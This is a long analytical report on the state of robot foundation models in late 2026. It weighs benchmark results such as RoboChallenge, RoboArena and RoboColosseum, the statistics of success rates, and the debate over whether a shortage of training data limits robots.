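If GPT-3 got a sum wrong, the mistake did little harm, because the user could try again or ask for ten answers and keep the best. A robot that clears the table every evening with 80 percent success will fail about six times a month. Sometimes it will leave a cup behind, and sometimes it will break a glass. A household robot could therefore be unsellable even with a success rate that made a chatbot popular.

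The usual reply is to start with tasks where mistakes do little harm or the robot can try again. A simpler reply in Gao's case is that he promised only an attempt. The objection therefore doesn't rule out his milestone, but it does make it less exciting, since few people would pay for a robot that can only make a reasonable attempt at clearing their table.

Robots also spread more slowly than software. OpenAI offered ChatGPT free to anyone with a web browser, but hardly anyone would have a robot to run even a perfect robot brain if it were finished tomorrow. Chinese companies shipped just over 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, close to the world total, and The Next Web reported that most of the customers were still universities and research institutes. A software update could still improve many existing robots at once. Wang He expects the number in use to jump to hundreds of thousands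 or even millions once models can work without training for each task, though factories would have to build those robots first.

Another objection concerns the size of robot models. Zhang Jianzhong, the head of the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads, said in August 2026 that most Chinese robot models were orders of magnitude smaller than early language models with around 100 billion parameters. 杨 and 贺 (2026) reported that companies had trained many of them on a few dozen graphics processors or fewer. The gap also exists outside China. The two main networks in Physical Intelligence's π0.7 together have just under 5 billion parameters, about a thirty-sixth of GPT-3's total.

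Zhang sells the processors that would close this gap, and parameter counts are a poor guide to usefulness. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. A robot also has to react within a fraction of a second, so a very large model would be a handicap unless it ran much faster than today's. But the small models may lack GPT-3's breadth. The smaller language models in the 2020 experiments were much worse at picking up a task from examples, and nobody knows yet how large a robot model must be to pick up a movement task from examples.

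### Will there be a moment at all?

Gao Jiyang, the founder of Galaxea, another Chinese robot company, doubts that robots will have an obvious turning point. Everyone could try a language model on their phone, he told the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2026), but a robot may start work in one place without anyone elsewhere knowing. He suggested that people may notice years later that robots are everywhere and not remember which year it began. He expects robots to start working in one setting after another as they become more precise. Centimetre accuracy is enough for sorting parcels and loading machines, but assembly and plugging in cables need millimetre accuracy.

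AgiBot co-founder Peng Zhihui also played down the idea of a single technical breakthrough. He said the real turning point was products becoming part of ordinary work, which he attributed to models, reliable hardware and data from deployed robots maturing together.

Language models offer some support for this view. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of increasing size and found that the average score across dozens of tests rose fairly smoothly, while scores on individual skills rose much less evenly. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right about half the time, and GPT-3 almost never missed one. If robots develop the same way, researchers who track average scores will see steady progress, but a family that wants its table cleared will see no improvement for years before robots quite suddenly become able to do it.

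ChatGPT's history also weakens the assumption that a breakthrough with the public needs a sudden technical leap. The GPT-3.5 model behind it finished training in early 2022, months before the launch. OpenAI then trained it for conversation and let everyone use it that November. A robot company could have a similar success with a model that specialists had known about for some time, though it would need many robots ready to ship.

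Gao Jiyang's argument is convincing as a forecast of how robots will enter workplaces, but it barely weakens Gao Yang's forecast, because GPT-3 had no mass-market moment either. Mainly developers used it, through a programming interface, and most of the public heard of the technology only when ChatGPT arrived. Robots could reach an equivalent point in 2027 without anybody outside the industry noticing, so public excitement, or the lack of it, would be poor evidence about whether Gao Yang was right.

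### What would show that a robot had got there

Gao Yang didn't think a checklist could assess a robot. He suggested to KrASIA that a visitor crumple a shirt into a ball, throw it on the table and see whether the robot can still fold it, then hand the robot trousers or a jacket. The test's one strength is that the visitor, not the company, chooses the challenge. But it covers only one kind of chore, and seeing one success doesn't tell the visitor whether the robot succeeds 50 percent of the time or 95 percent.

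A better test would borrow from how OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3. Spirit AI would hand over its model and then leave it unchanged. Outside testers would choose, say, 20 kitchens and 50 chores, and people with no connection to the company would give the instructions in their own words. Trying each chore once in each kitchen would give 1,000 attempts.

The numbers need to be that large because small trials give imprecise results. With 20 attempts, a measured success rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of nearly 18 percentage points either way. With 1,000 attempts, the margin is about 2.5 points, or somewhat more in practice because attempts in the same kitchen tend to succeed or fail together.

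Testers would also have to make sure that the kitchens and chores were new to the robot. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found only 17, so memory could not explain the score. A robot company could run a similar search through its recordings and report separately on the chores with no close match. This check would matter at Spirit AI because about 1,000 contractors record movements for it in homes and factories, and a test kitchen assumed to be new might be one where a contractor had already recorded.

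Judges who don't know which company made the robot would watch a video of each attempt and give two scores, one for whether the attempt was reasonable and one for whether the table was clear at the end. They should also record breakages, human help and the time taken. Gao Yang gave no pass mark for his milestone, but reasonable attempts at more than half of the chores would be a fair minimum, as long as the testers fix the figure in advance. The second score would show how far the robot was from the 70 or 80 percent that he and the two Wangs have in mind for the later stage.

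One further experiment would show whether the robot deserves the comparison with GPT-3, whose scores generally rose as its prompt contained more examples. The testers would demonstrate a chore the robot had failed, such as clearing the table, first once and then five or ten times, without updating the robot's parameters. If the robot gets better after watching, it has the ability that made GPT-3 important. If it improves only after retraining, it may still be a good product, but the comparison with GPT-3 would be wrong.

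## How capable are robot brains at the end of 2026?

At the end of 2026, the best robot brains do many simple jobs reliably after training on them, but they usually fail at jobs they haven't trained on. Spirit AI has ranked first in a public test of each. Its model succeeded half the time in the test of trained jobs, which provided up to 1,000 practice examples per task. It narrowly beat Nvidia in the test of untrained jobs, but the scores don't show how often either company's robot finished the job.

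### RoboChallenge: 30 tasks on a table

RoboChallenge is an online testing service run by the robotics company Dexmal with Hugging Face. Its first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tasks on or around a table, such as stacking bowls, folding a dishcloth and plugging in a network cable. It uses four types of robot arm and no humanoids. Developers download the recorded demonstrations, fine-tune their model on them and control the arms over the internet (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025, *RoboChallenge*).

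Each model gets ten attempts per task, or 300 in all. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes every critical stage. A separate score gives partial credit of up to ten points per attempt. In the drawer-opening task, the robot earns two points for reaching the drawer, three for turning its gripper towards the handle, four for pulling the drawer open and one for moving the arm back. The robot loses half a point for each retry.

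In January 2026 Spirit v1.5 took first place on the benchmark with a score of 66.09 and a success rate of 50.33 percent, according to *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark*, an article on a Hangzhou government website. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 had scored 61.84, with a success rate of 42.67 percent. Those rates correspond to 151 and 128 successes out of 300 attempts each. If the attempts are treated as independent, the margin of error on the gap is about 8 percentage points, slightly more than the gap. Spirit v1.5 was probably better at these 30 tasks, but another model might have won on a different 30.

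The benchmark allows developers to fine-tune a separate model for every task, and π0.5 scored 42.67 percent using 30 such models. Spirit AI probably did the same, since one of the two models it released is fine-tuned to put objects into a box, which is a Table30 task. When testers instead trained a single π0.5 model for all the tasks on each type of robot, using about 50 examples per task, the success rate fell to 17.67 percent. The lower figure is more relevant to Gao's forecast, because a robot that takes spoken requests can't load a new fine-tuned model for each one.

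But generalist models have improved quickly. By February 2026 the DM0 model had reached 37.3 percent, according to Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*. The site lists it beside π0.5's 17.67 percent, so DM0 apparently competed as a generalist too.

A large weakness of RoboChallenge is that the models run on the developers' own computers, so the organisers can't check which model is controlling the arm, or even whether a person is. Yakefu and colleagues say they rely on developers' honesty and encourage them to publish their models. Spirit AI published v1.5, so others can repeat the test.

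### RoboArena: blind comparisons

RoboArena tests models on tasks they haven't specifically trained for. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) set it up at seven universities, all using the same type of single robot arm on a movable table. An evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction and runs two models one after the other from the same starting position, without knowing which is which. The evaluator then scores each model's progress from 0 to 100 and picks a favourite.

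Software turns these preferences into a ranking. In the basic version, each model has a rating, and the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Atreya and colleagues also estimate how hard each task is, because there is little to learn about which model is better when both fail at an impossible task.

In June 2026, Spirit v1.6 scored 1,924, Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy 1,881 and Nvidia's DreamZero 1,763, as The Next Web reported. NVIDIA calls these Elo scores, after the rating system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that A beats B is:

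P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Spirit AI's 43-point lead over Nvidia's best model gives it a 56 percent chance of winning a given comparison, and its 161-point lead over DreamZero gives it a 72 percent chance. Distinguishing a 56 percent win rate from an even match with reasonable confidence would take about 250 direct comparisons. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that RoboArena had marked Spirit AI's rating as coming from a small sample. Its first place may therefore have been partly luck, though it does put v1.6 among the strongest models of that month. Nvidia helped develop the benchmark, so Spirit AI was not competing on a benchmark of its own.

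The ranking measures only relative quality. A model that lifts the cup and then drops it beats one that never touches it. Atreya and colleagues found that evaluators often gave two models the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently.

Spirit AI announced the result on the same day as its 1.5 billion yuan funding round. *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026) attributes the claim of first place to the company.

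Both leads are old by the standards of this field. In Playground's index, which combines several benchmarks, nine of the ten highest-ranked models in late November 2026 had come out in the previous three months, so at most one of the ten could be as old as Spirit v1.6. The two leading language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, came out that month.

### Ninety percent in a structured living room

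Reuters reported the 90 percent success rate on simple tasks in a single sentence, and International Business Times attributed it to Spirit AI itself. Neither outlet named a task or gave the number of attempts, which affects how precise the figure is. Nine successes in ten attempts would be consistent with a true rate of about 60 to 98 percent, and 90 in 100 with a rate of about 83 to 94 percent.

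The conditions matter even more. "Structured" suggests a tidy room with things in expected places, but it could also mean a room where the robot had trained. Readers would also need to know whether second tries counted, whether anyone helped the robot and how long it took.

A company can also inflate its own figure unintentionally. Yakefu and colleagues found that a model's developers got better results than other testers. The developers placed the objects in seemingly random positions, but drifted towards spots where the model had already done well. RoboChallenge now lays a reference photograph over the live camera image, and testers move the objects until the two match.

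The 90 percent figure is believable if the robots had practised the tasks. In 2025 a fine-tuned π0.5 put a cup on a coaster in nine of ten attempts and stacked three bowls every time. The same figure would be remarkable if the rooms and tasks were new to the robots, because the best published results under those conditions are far lower.

### From one step to ten

The 35 percent chance of finishing a ten-step chore, at 90 percent per step, assumes no second tries and independent failures. The ability to recover changes it a lot. Let p be the chance of success at one step, and r the chance that the robot notices a failure and is able to try again once. The chance of completing a chore of n steps is then:

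P = (p + (1 − p) · r · p)ⁿ

A robot that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time finishes a 10-step task 57 percent of the time if it can retry half of its failed steps once. If it can retry every failed step once, it finishes 90 percent of the time.

Independence is also a strong assumption. If the robot always succeeds at nine of ten steps and always fails at the tenth, it averages 90 percent per step but never finishes the chore. If all its failures instead come from one cause, such as bad light on one evening in ten, it finishes 90 percent of the time without any retries. A 90 percent average for single steps is therefore compatible with almost any completion rate for a long chore, so that rate has to be measured on whole chores.

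In such tests, robots often get most of the way and then fail. On Table30, π0.5 earned 60 percent of the points for sorting three books onto a shelf but failed to complete the task in any of ten attempts. In *RoboColosseum*, a much larger study from autumn 2026, a model called MolmoAct2 got a laptop's lid at least almost closed in 24 of 25 attempts but fully closed it in only seven.

Repetition seems to do less harm than the arithmetic suggests. The Table30 tasks that repeat a skill at least three times had an average success rate of 22 percent across the five entries tested, the same as the average for all 30 tasks. Yakefu and colleagues think this is because nearly every task is difficult in some way, so the repetitive ones don't stand out.

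Household chores in simulation have been harder. In November 2025 the best entry on Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* for its BEHAVIOR contest completed 12.4 percent of full tasks in the held-out test. Performance on long tasks has improved since. In December 2026 the Chinese company Qianjue announced a score of 75.7 percent on LADDER-Lite, a benchmark for long tasks. 齐 (2026), in *75.7%！清华系具身大脑公司拿下 LADDER-Lite 最高公开成绩*, called it the best public score so far. Qianjue's system is an agent, software that decides each next step itself, which suggests that better planning accounts for part of the improvement.

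### Unfamiliar places and tasks

The test closest to Gao's forecast ran from 17 September to 28 October 2026. For *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent robots to 124 sites, including homes in Malaysia, factories in China, and offices, libraries and food courts. The evaluators made up tasks with whatever objects were there and wrote the instructions in ordinary language. Five VLAs and three general language models, none trained for the particular tasks, took part in 5,699 blind comparisons.

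The researchers sorted the tasks into six groups, such as picking and placing, opening and closing, and handling soft objects. No model succeeded more than 13 percent of the time in any group. The robots succeeded in 30.7 percent of attempts at tasks that people had rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, but in only 0.4 percent of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10.

The same study shows how much practice helps. In separate trials, the researchers gave each VLA 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded at the test site with the same robot, then had it attempt the task 25 times. They used five tasks per robot, so each figure below averages 125 attempts.

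| Robot | Best model after practice | Weakest model after practice |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a cheap single arm | GR00T N1.7, 82 percent | LingBot-VLA v2, 37 percent |
| Franka, a research arm | π0.5, 84 percent | G0.5, 16 percent |
| Bimanual-YAM, two arms | π0.5, 94 percent | GR00T N1.7, 20 percent |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | All five models, 0 percent | All five models, 0 percent |

On the Franka, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs without practice and first with it, while G0.5 ranked second without practice and last with it. A high rank on a benchmark like Table30, where models train on the tasks, is therefore poor evidence that a model can handle an unfamiliar request. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of trials used different tasks and different starting versions of the models.

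The results are most discouraging for the humanoid, on which the five models did not complete a single task in 625 attempts, even after 100 demonstrations of each task. The tasks were putting a plate in a rack, carrying a box, folding a towel, loading a washing machine and hanging up keys. A walking humanoid has to keep its balance and position its body as well as its hands, so these results probably understate what Spirit AI's wheeled robots can do.

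Nguyen and colleagues did not test the newest or best-funded robot models, including Spirit v1.6, π0.7 and those of Google DeepMind, Figure and Generalist AI. Physical Intelligence built π0.5 to work in homes absent from its training data, but it is a 2025 model, and a newer one might do much better. The low success rates also partly reflect the tasks that evaluators chose. Still, the study recorded thousands of attempts that the developers did not choose, whereas many companies publish videos of their robots' successes.

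### Language models at the controls

Overall, the language models did at least as well as the specialised vision-language-action models (VLAs). In 901 comparisons, the language model made more progress in 394, the VLA made more in 265, and the two tied in 242. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did clearly better than the VLAs they were compared with, while Grok 4.7 did worse.

GPT-6 Astra's skill at robotics came as a surprise, because OpenAI had promoted the model for its use of computers, including 3D modelling. A week after its release in September, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and a set of brushes and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). By its fifth try, the painting was strikingly good.

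The robotics company XDOF has a test called Ember-0, in which a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. Some tasks require reasoning about objects as well as grasping them, such as pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6 percent, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 percent, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

Models did worse on other tests from the same month. Robots' Last Exam tests models in real jobs such as making milk tea, brewing coffee and working a till. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for physical control, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). Passing two-fifths of a set of short exercises evidently doesn't mean a model can do these jobs.

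In one of these tests, models learn in a way close to how GPT-3 learned from examples in its prompt. Artificial Analysis lets each model practise a task five times with a simulated humanoid and keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then tests the model in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

### Caps, cloth and cables

Gao gives unscrewing a bottle cap as an example of a difficult task. A robot must hold the bottle still, grip the cap hard enough to turn it but not so hard that it slips or bends, and then let go and grip again. Cameras provide little information about force, and the fingers hide the cap from view.

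Benchmark results support Gao's view that precision is a weak point. On Table30, tasks that required accurate positioning had an average success rate of 18 percent, against 25 percent for the others. Yakefu and colleagues point out that the models saw images of only 224 by 224 pixels. Even the best model plugged in the network cable in only two of ten attempts. But precision has recently started to improve. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. Over the next three months, the leading model's odds of outscoring a rival on these tasks rose 21-fold.

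Robots did even worse with soft objects, averaging 8 percent on Table30. Unlike a mug, a cloth folds and stretches when a robot lifts it, and its corners can end up hidden. But the difficulty depends heavily on the task. After practice, one model in *RoboColosseum* put a towel into a basket 25 times out of 25, because the towel could land in any shape. Unfolding a T-shirt is harder, and robots failed in all 143 valid attempts on Ember-0 before GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. The same model was also the first to tie a knot.

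The models' lowest average on Table30, 5 percent, was on tasks where the same picture can appear at different stages, such as pressing three buttons in order. These models looked at only one moment at a time. Newer designs that also use earlier images or written notes should help, so this weakness is probably easier to fix than the handling of cloth.

Some failures may be caused by the gripper rather than the robot brain. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with 18 real-world tasks, tests for this by having people with more than 1,500 hours of teleoperation experience do the same tasks through the same arms. If a person can do a task this way and a model can't, better software should be enough to close the gap.

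### How far away is the milestone?

Gao's milestone requires only a reasonable attempt, so partial progress is a better measure of it than success rates. In the tests at unfamiliar sites, Nguyen and colleagues found average progress of 57 percent on the easier tasks and 3.5 percent on the hardest. Robot arms already often make what most people would call a reasonable attempt at simple tabletop requests, but they barely get started on hard tasks.

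This makes Gao's date plausible for robot arms and simple chores. It is much less certain for humanoids, which averaged only 13 to 23 percent progress on five tasks they had practised. If the milestone is a humanoid that makes a sensible attempt at most things a person might ask for in an unfamiliar kitchen, no published test shows one close to it.

The pace of improvement is the best argument for optimism. The leading model currently completes about one in ten of the hardest RoboDojo tasks. Playground calculates that this would rise to about nine in ten by late 2027 if progress continued as fast as it has since September, but only to about one in four at the average pace of the past two years. The faster projection extends three months of progress over a year, and most of the recent jump came from two language models released eight days apart. Dedicated robot models, the kind Spirit AI makes,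 have stayed on the slower trend.

Even the fast trend may not be enough for the stronger version of the forecast, in which humanoids complete most general-purpose tasks in 2027. At unfamiliar sites in October 2026, the best models completed no more than 13 percent of tasks of any kind, using arms fixed to a table or trolley.

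## Is a shortage of data what holds robot brains back?

In its early story on Gao's forecast, Reuters put the long wait for household robots down to a "data bottleneck". The reasoning behind that phrase, which many robot companies share, goes like this:

1. Language models improved predictably as developers trained them on more text.
2. Robot models also improve predictably with more data.
3. Nobody can download enough recordings of physical work from the web.
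4. Progress therefore has to wait while companies make the recordings.

The evidence for the second step has become much stronger since 2025. The third step is true of only some kinds of data. Even if all four steps hold, they don't imply an eight-year wait.

### What more text did for language models

A scaling law for a language model describes how its error in predicting the next token falls as training grows. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a paper from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, sums up the research as showing that performance improves predictably when data, computing power and model size grow together. The data for language models was cheap to collect because people had already written the text for other purposes. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world had about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text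 in 2024. That is a thousand times what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

Only the error is predictable, however. Individual skills can still arrive suddenly, as two-digit addition did in GPT-3.

### What more data has done for robots

Robot researchers measure progress in two ways. The first is prediction error, the difference between the movement a model predicts and the movement a person made in a recording the model wasn't trained on. It is easy to measure and tends to give smooth curves. Customers care about the second, success on real tasks, but measuring it requires running a robot hundreds of times.

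Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, measured both. They trained Nvidia models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video of people working, then fine-tuned each model on 20 to 100 robot demonstrations of each of five tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. The average task score, which gives partial credit and runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The prediction error L followed this line almost exactly:

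L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(D)

Zheng and colleagues define D as hours of video, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible, so D must be in thousands of hours. On that reading, the error fell from 0.024 to 0.015, and each doubling of the data reduced it by about 0.002. The line would reach zero at roughly 3 million hours, so it has to flatten, probably before the 10 million hours that some companies want to collect.

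The robotics company Generalist fitted a different curve in Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of recorded movements, and D_c and α are constants fitted for each task. Under this law the error never reaches zero, and halving the error always requires multiplying the data by the same factor.

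Xiaomi's researchers tested whether lower error leads to better robots. They trained models on up to 20,000 hours of recordings that people made with hand-held grippers, gave every model the same further training on robot data, and tested each one on four tidying jobs in unfamiliar rooms. The success rate was 26 percent without the gripper recordings, 53 percent with 2,500 hours of them, 69 percent with 10,000 and 75 percent with 20,000. The first 2,500 hours added 27 percentage points, and the last 10,000 added six.

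AgiBot set a harder test in *GE-Act 2.0* (2026). Its robots attempted each of 100 tasks ten times, without practicing them first and with objects and scenes that were not in the training data. The table also includes *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), which used recordings from nine types of robot, and the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), which tested success in simulation.

| Work | Training data | Prediction error | Success on tasks |
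|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, November 2025 | Up to 270,000 hours | Fell as a power law | Rose on real robots |
| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, January 2026 | 3,000 to 20,000 hours | No figure | Rose throughout on real robots |
| Zheng and colleagues, February 2026 | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | 0.024 to 0.015 | Score of 0.30 to 0.71 on a real robot |
| *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, June 2026 | 1 to 100 percent of its dataset | Fell steadily | Rose to 50 or 57 percent in simulation, depending on how the model controlled the arm |
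| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, July 2026 | 0 to 20,000 hours | Fell with more data | 26 to 75 percent on real robots |
| *GE-Act 2.0*, September 2026 | 300 to 30,000 hours | No figure | 17 to 44 percent on a real robot |

Most of these results come from companies testing their own models, and AgiBot notes that it did not give each model the same computing power, so part of its gain may come from longer training. Still, the second step of the argument is fairly well supported, because teams using different robots and data found the same trend, and five of the six found it in tasks on real robots.

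The content of the recordings matters a great deal. AgiBot counted how many hours of its data covered each skill. Its robots succeeded at wiping, which had 824 hours, 77 percent of the time. They succeeded at sweeping, a similar movement with 65 hours, 3 percent of the time. They failed all 240 attempts to work a zip, which had 16 hours. Across 19 skills, those with ten times as many hours tended to have about seven times the odds of success. Harder skills may also be rarer in the data, so the hours probably don't explain the whole difference.

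Tasks that require precision also need more data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found that the failure rate on three tasks, including putting a peg in a hole, fell as a power law with more demonstrations, but the number of demonstrations needed rose steeply as the tasks demanded more accuracy. This may be one reason Gao's robots still have trouble with bottle caps.

### Does anyone need to record robots?

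The text used to train language models was already on the web, whereas robot training data has to be recorded. "One minute of data takes one minute of real time", a researcher says in *Teaching robots*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. But thousands of people can record at once. In November 2025, Generalist was adding over 10,000 hours of data a week, about what 250 people would record working 40 hours each without breaks.

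Much of that data doesn't involve a robot. In April 2026 Generalist released GEN-1. Its initial training used half a million hours of data from devices worn by people, and no robot data. After about one hour of robot data per task, it averaged 99 percent success on a handful of jobs such as folding boxes and packing phones. Models without the initial training averaged 19 percent. Generalist chose the tasks and says others it tried did not reach this level.

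Another company, Rhoda AI, makes a bolder claim in Koetsier's interview *Rhoda AI*. It says that learning from internet video cut the robot data it needs from more than 10,000 hours to between eight and ten. If that holds up on other robots, part of the third step is wrong. For now, the safer reading is that companies can't download the data they want but can pay people to produce it, so the shortage is partly a matter of money.

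### How many hours exist, and how many are enough?

In 2023, the largest robot datasets in research held a few tens of hours of data, according to Karl Pertsch of Berkeley and Stanford in IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*. The shared Open X dataset raised that to about 2,000 hours. Estimates since then differ widely on how much data exists and how much is needed.

Wang Xiaogang of ACE Robotics said in March 2026 that the industry's data remained at the 100,000-hour level, according to CnTechPost's *SenseTime co-founder predicts robot 'ChatGPT moment' still 2 years away*. Generalist had reported 270,000 hours four months earlier, so Wang's figure was either out of date or covered a narrower set of data.

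The figure of 500,000 hours of high-quality data worldwide comes from the Chinese company Qiangnao Technology, which also said that a general robot model needs at least 10 million. Gasgoo's *Embodied Intelligence Data, How Long Until Supply Is Sufficient?* (2026) reports both numbers from a Shanghai trade fair but doesn't explain how either was calculated. Four days later, DoNews' *比「算力荒」更致命，「数据荒」正在带来灾难？* (2026) repeated the 500,000 as an industry estimate without naming Qiangnao. The figure was for early 2026, but Generalist alone had more than 500,000 hours by April of that year. By September, AgiBot's subsidiary Maniformer said it had over a million, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026). The 500,000-hour figure is now out of date and was probably too low from the start.

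Estimates of how much data is enough differ by up to a factor of a thousand. In a panel discussion published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅 as *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026), Zheng Yujing, technology chief of a robot-data company, suggested at least 100,000 to 1 million hours for handling objects with a VLA. Yao Maoqing of AgiBot wants 100 million hours, which he expects to give 70 to 80 percent success on common tasks, according to Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026). Yao also runs Maniformer, which sells data.

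Peng Pai, co-founder of a company that makes street-cleaning robots, told the same panel that nobody can yet verify or refute such thresholds. He said many of them come from converting language models' token counts into hours.

### From hours to tokens

Yao converts text into hours of speech, equating the 100 trillion tokens used for the largest language models with 10 billion hours of talking, or 10,000 tokens an hour. At that rate, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens come to 30 million hours. Yao has also said that robots have 1/20,000 as much data as language models. Dividing 10 billion hours by 20,000 gives 500,000 hours, so his ratio and Qiangnao's total may well be the same estimate in two forms.

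But robot models process images, and for one camera the number of tokens is:

tokens = hours × 3,600 × f × k

Here f is the number of frames per second that the model uses and k is the number of tokens per frame. Both vary a lot. AgiBot's image encoder compresses a frame to 24 tokens, while two standard encoders would use 384 for the same picture. Zheng and colleagues used video with 30 frames a second, whereas a model such as π0.7 takes past frames one second apart as input.

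| Assumption | Tokens per hour | Hours that match GPT-3's text |
|---|---|---|
| Text counted as speech | 10,000 | 30 million |
| 1 frame a second, 24 tokens each | 86,400 | 3.5 million |
| 1 frame a second, 384 tokens each | 1.4 million | 217,000 |
| 30 frames a second, 24 tokens each | 2.6 million | 116,000 |
| 30 frames a second, 384 tokens each | 41 million | 7,200 |

Maniformer's million hours is therefore either a thirtieth of GPT-3's training data or almost 140 times as much. By the measure in the last row, robot models passed GPT-3 in amount of training data years ago, yet they plainly don't have its breadth.

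A token of video usually carries far less information than a token of text, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical. Peng said that driving 100 kilometres on an empty road might teach a robot almost nothing, while one plastic bag at a busy market crossing could reveal that its laser sensor and cameras give conflicting readings. A token count doesn't reflect this difference, so it is a poor basis for any threshold.

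### Goldberg's 100,000 years

The best-known estimate of the gap is in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, by the Berkeley roboticist Goldberg (2025). He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset of teleoperated robots at the time held about one year of data and had taken about a year to collect. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

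The figure of 100,000 comes from a social media post by a researcher at Physical Intelligence, and other assumptions give other answers. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) assumes 300 words a minute and arrives at 100 million hours, or 20,000 years. That conversion implies that the reader stops for about ten hours a day, since reading nonstop would take 11,400 years.

The assumption of a constant collection rate has become the least realistic. A million hours is 114 years, which would shrink Goldberg's gap from 100,000-fold to less than 900-fold. Most of the new data comes from people rather than robots, so he might not accept all of it. But if he did, and the total doubled every six months, the rate Epoch AI found for language datasets, the gap would close in about five years. Goldberg had changed the wording in his talks by November 2025. MIT LIDS's *MIT Robotics Seminar*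 (2025) announces a "100,000x" gap. A ratio is the better measure because it doesn't imply an arrival date.

Goldberg proposed combining learned models with conventional engineering, putting robots to work on narrow jobs and letting them collect data as they earn money. He has a stake in this approach as co-founder of Ambi Robotics, whose parcel-sorting machines had gathered 22 years of data in four years.

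The editorial appeared alongside *Data will solve robotics and automation* (2025), the record of a debate at a May 2025 robotics conference in which Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues argued over whether huge sets of demonstrations will be enough. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, the field is divided, and one view in the debate was that robots will probably need both data and explicit mathematical models. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a commentary on the debate, makes the more practical point that access to data is already changing the field, whoever is right.

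Generalist announced its 270,000 hours of data under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Eight months later, Xiaomi's researchers called data volume the primary bottleneck. Both may be right about their own situation, since one company's private data doesn't help its competitors.

### Other explanations for slow progress

General language models did at least as well as specialised VLAs in the blind comparisons of autumn 2026. That result is the hardest to explain if robot brains lack only recordings of physical work. But the language models are weakest at delicate handling, so the shortage of data may limit how well robots use their hands much more than how well they plan.

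Many Chinese executives now say the industry has plenty of recordings but too few good ones. Lian He, an executive at a data supplier, told the 虎嗅 panel that a skilled collector works eight to ten hours a day but produces usable video for only a third to half of that time. Processing can cost three to five times as much as collection, according to 虎嗅's *具身智能的数据困境，不只在数量* (2026). Poor data can also make a model worse. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that an earlier model, OpenVLA, improved when its developers removed one large dataset. This view mostly refines the argument that robots lack data, because somebody still has to collect good recordings of rare situations.

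**Touch and force.** Cameras don't show friction, pressure or the start of a slip, and data on these is missing because the hardware to record it is lacking. Guo Junliang, who leads pretraining at Spirit AI, told the panel that the bigger obstacle was the sensors, not the models' ability to learn from touch. He pointed to FTP-1, a project with about 3,000 hours of touch recordings from several kinds of sensor and robot. Recordings made with a glove are also hard to transfer to a robot, because an object feels different through a gripper.

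**Hands and other hardware.** Some failures come from a robot's body rather than its training. One of AgiBot's two robots often dropped large cups while shaking them because its gripper could not hold them firmly. The other robot, which had a wider gripper, did better at this skill even though it supplied less than 2 percent of the training data. But bad results don't prove that a body is incapable. In *RoboColosseum*, all five models failed to put a plate in a rack with a Unitree G1. On a similar task, Zheng and colleagues trained first on human video and raised a G1's success rate by more than 30 percentage points, with separate software controlling its legs.

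A poorly designed model can waste good data. The Qwen researchers found that error fell steadily with more data in models that put every robot's movements into a common format. Liu Dong, who runs a Chinese robot company, told Gasgoo that his team once mixed over 200,000 recordings from more than 20 brands and found them unusable until it standardised them. Model size also matters. Generalist's models with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from extra data, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. Xiaomi's own results fit its diagnosis imperfectly, since going from 2.6 to 5.1 billion parameters raised the success rate by 14 percentage points, more than twice the gain from the last doubling of data.

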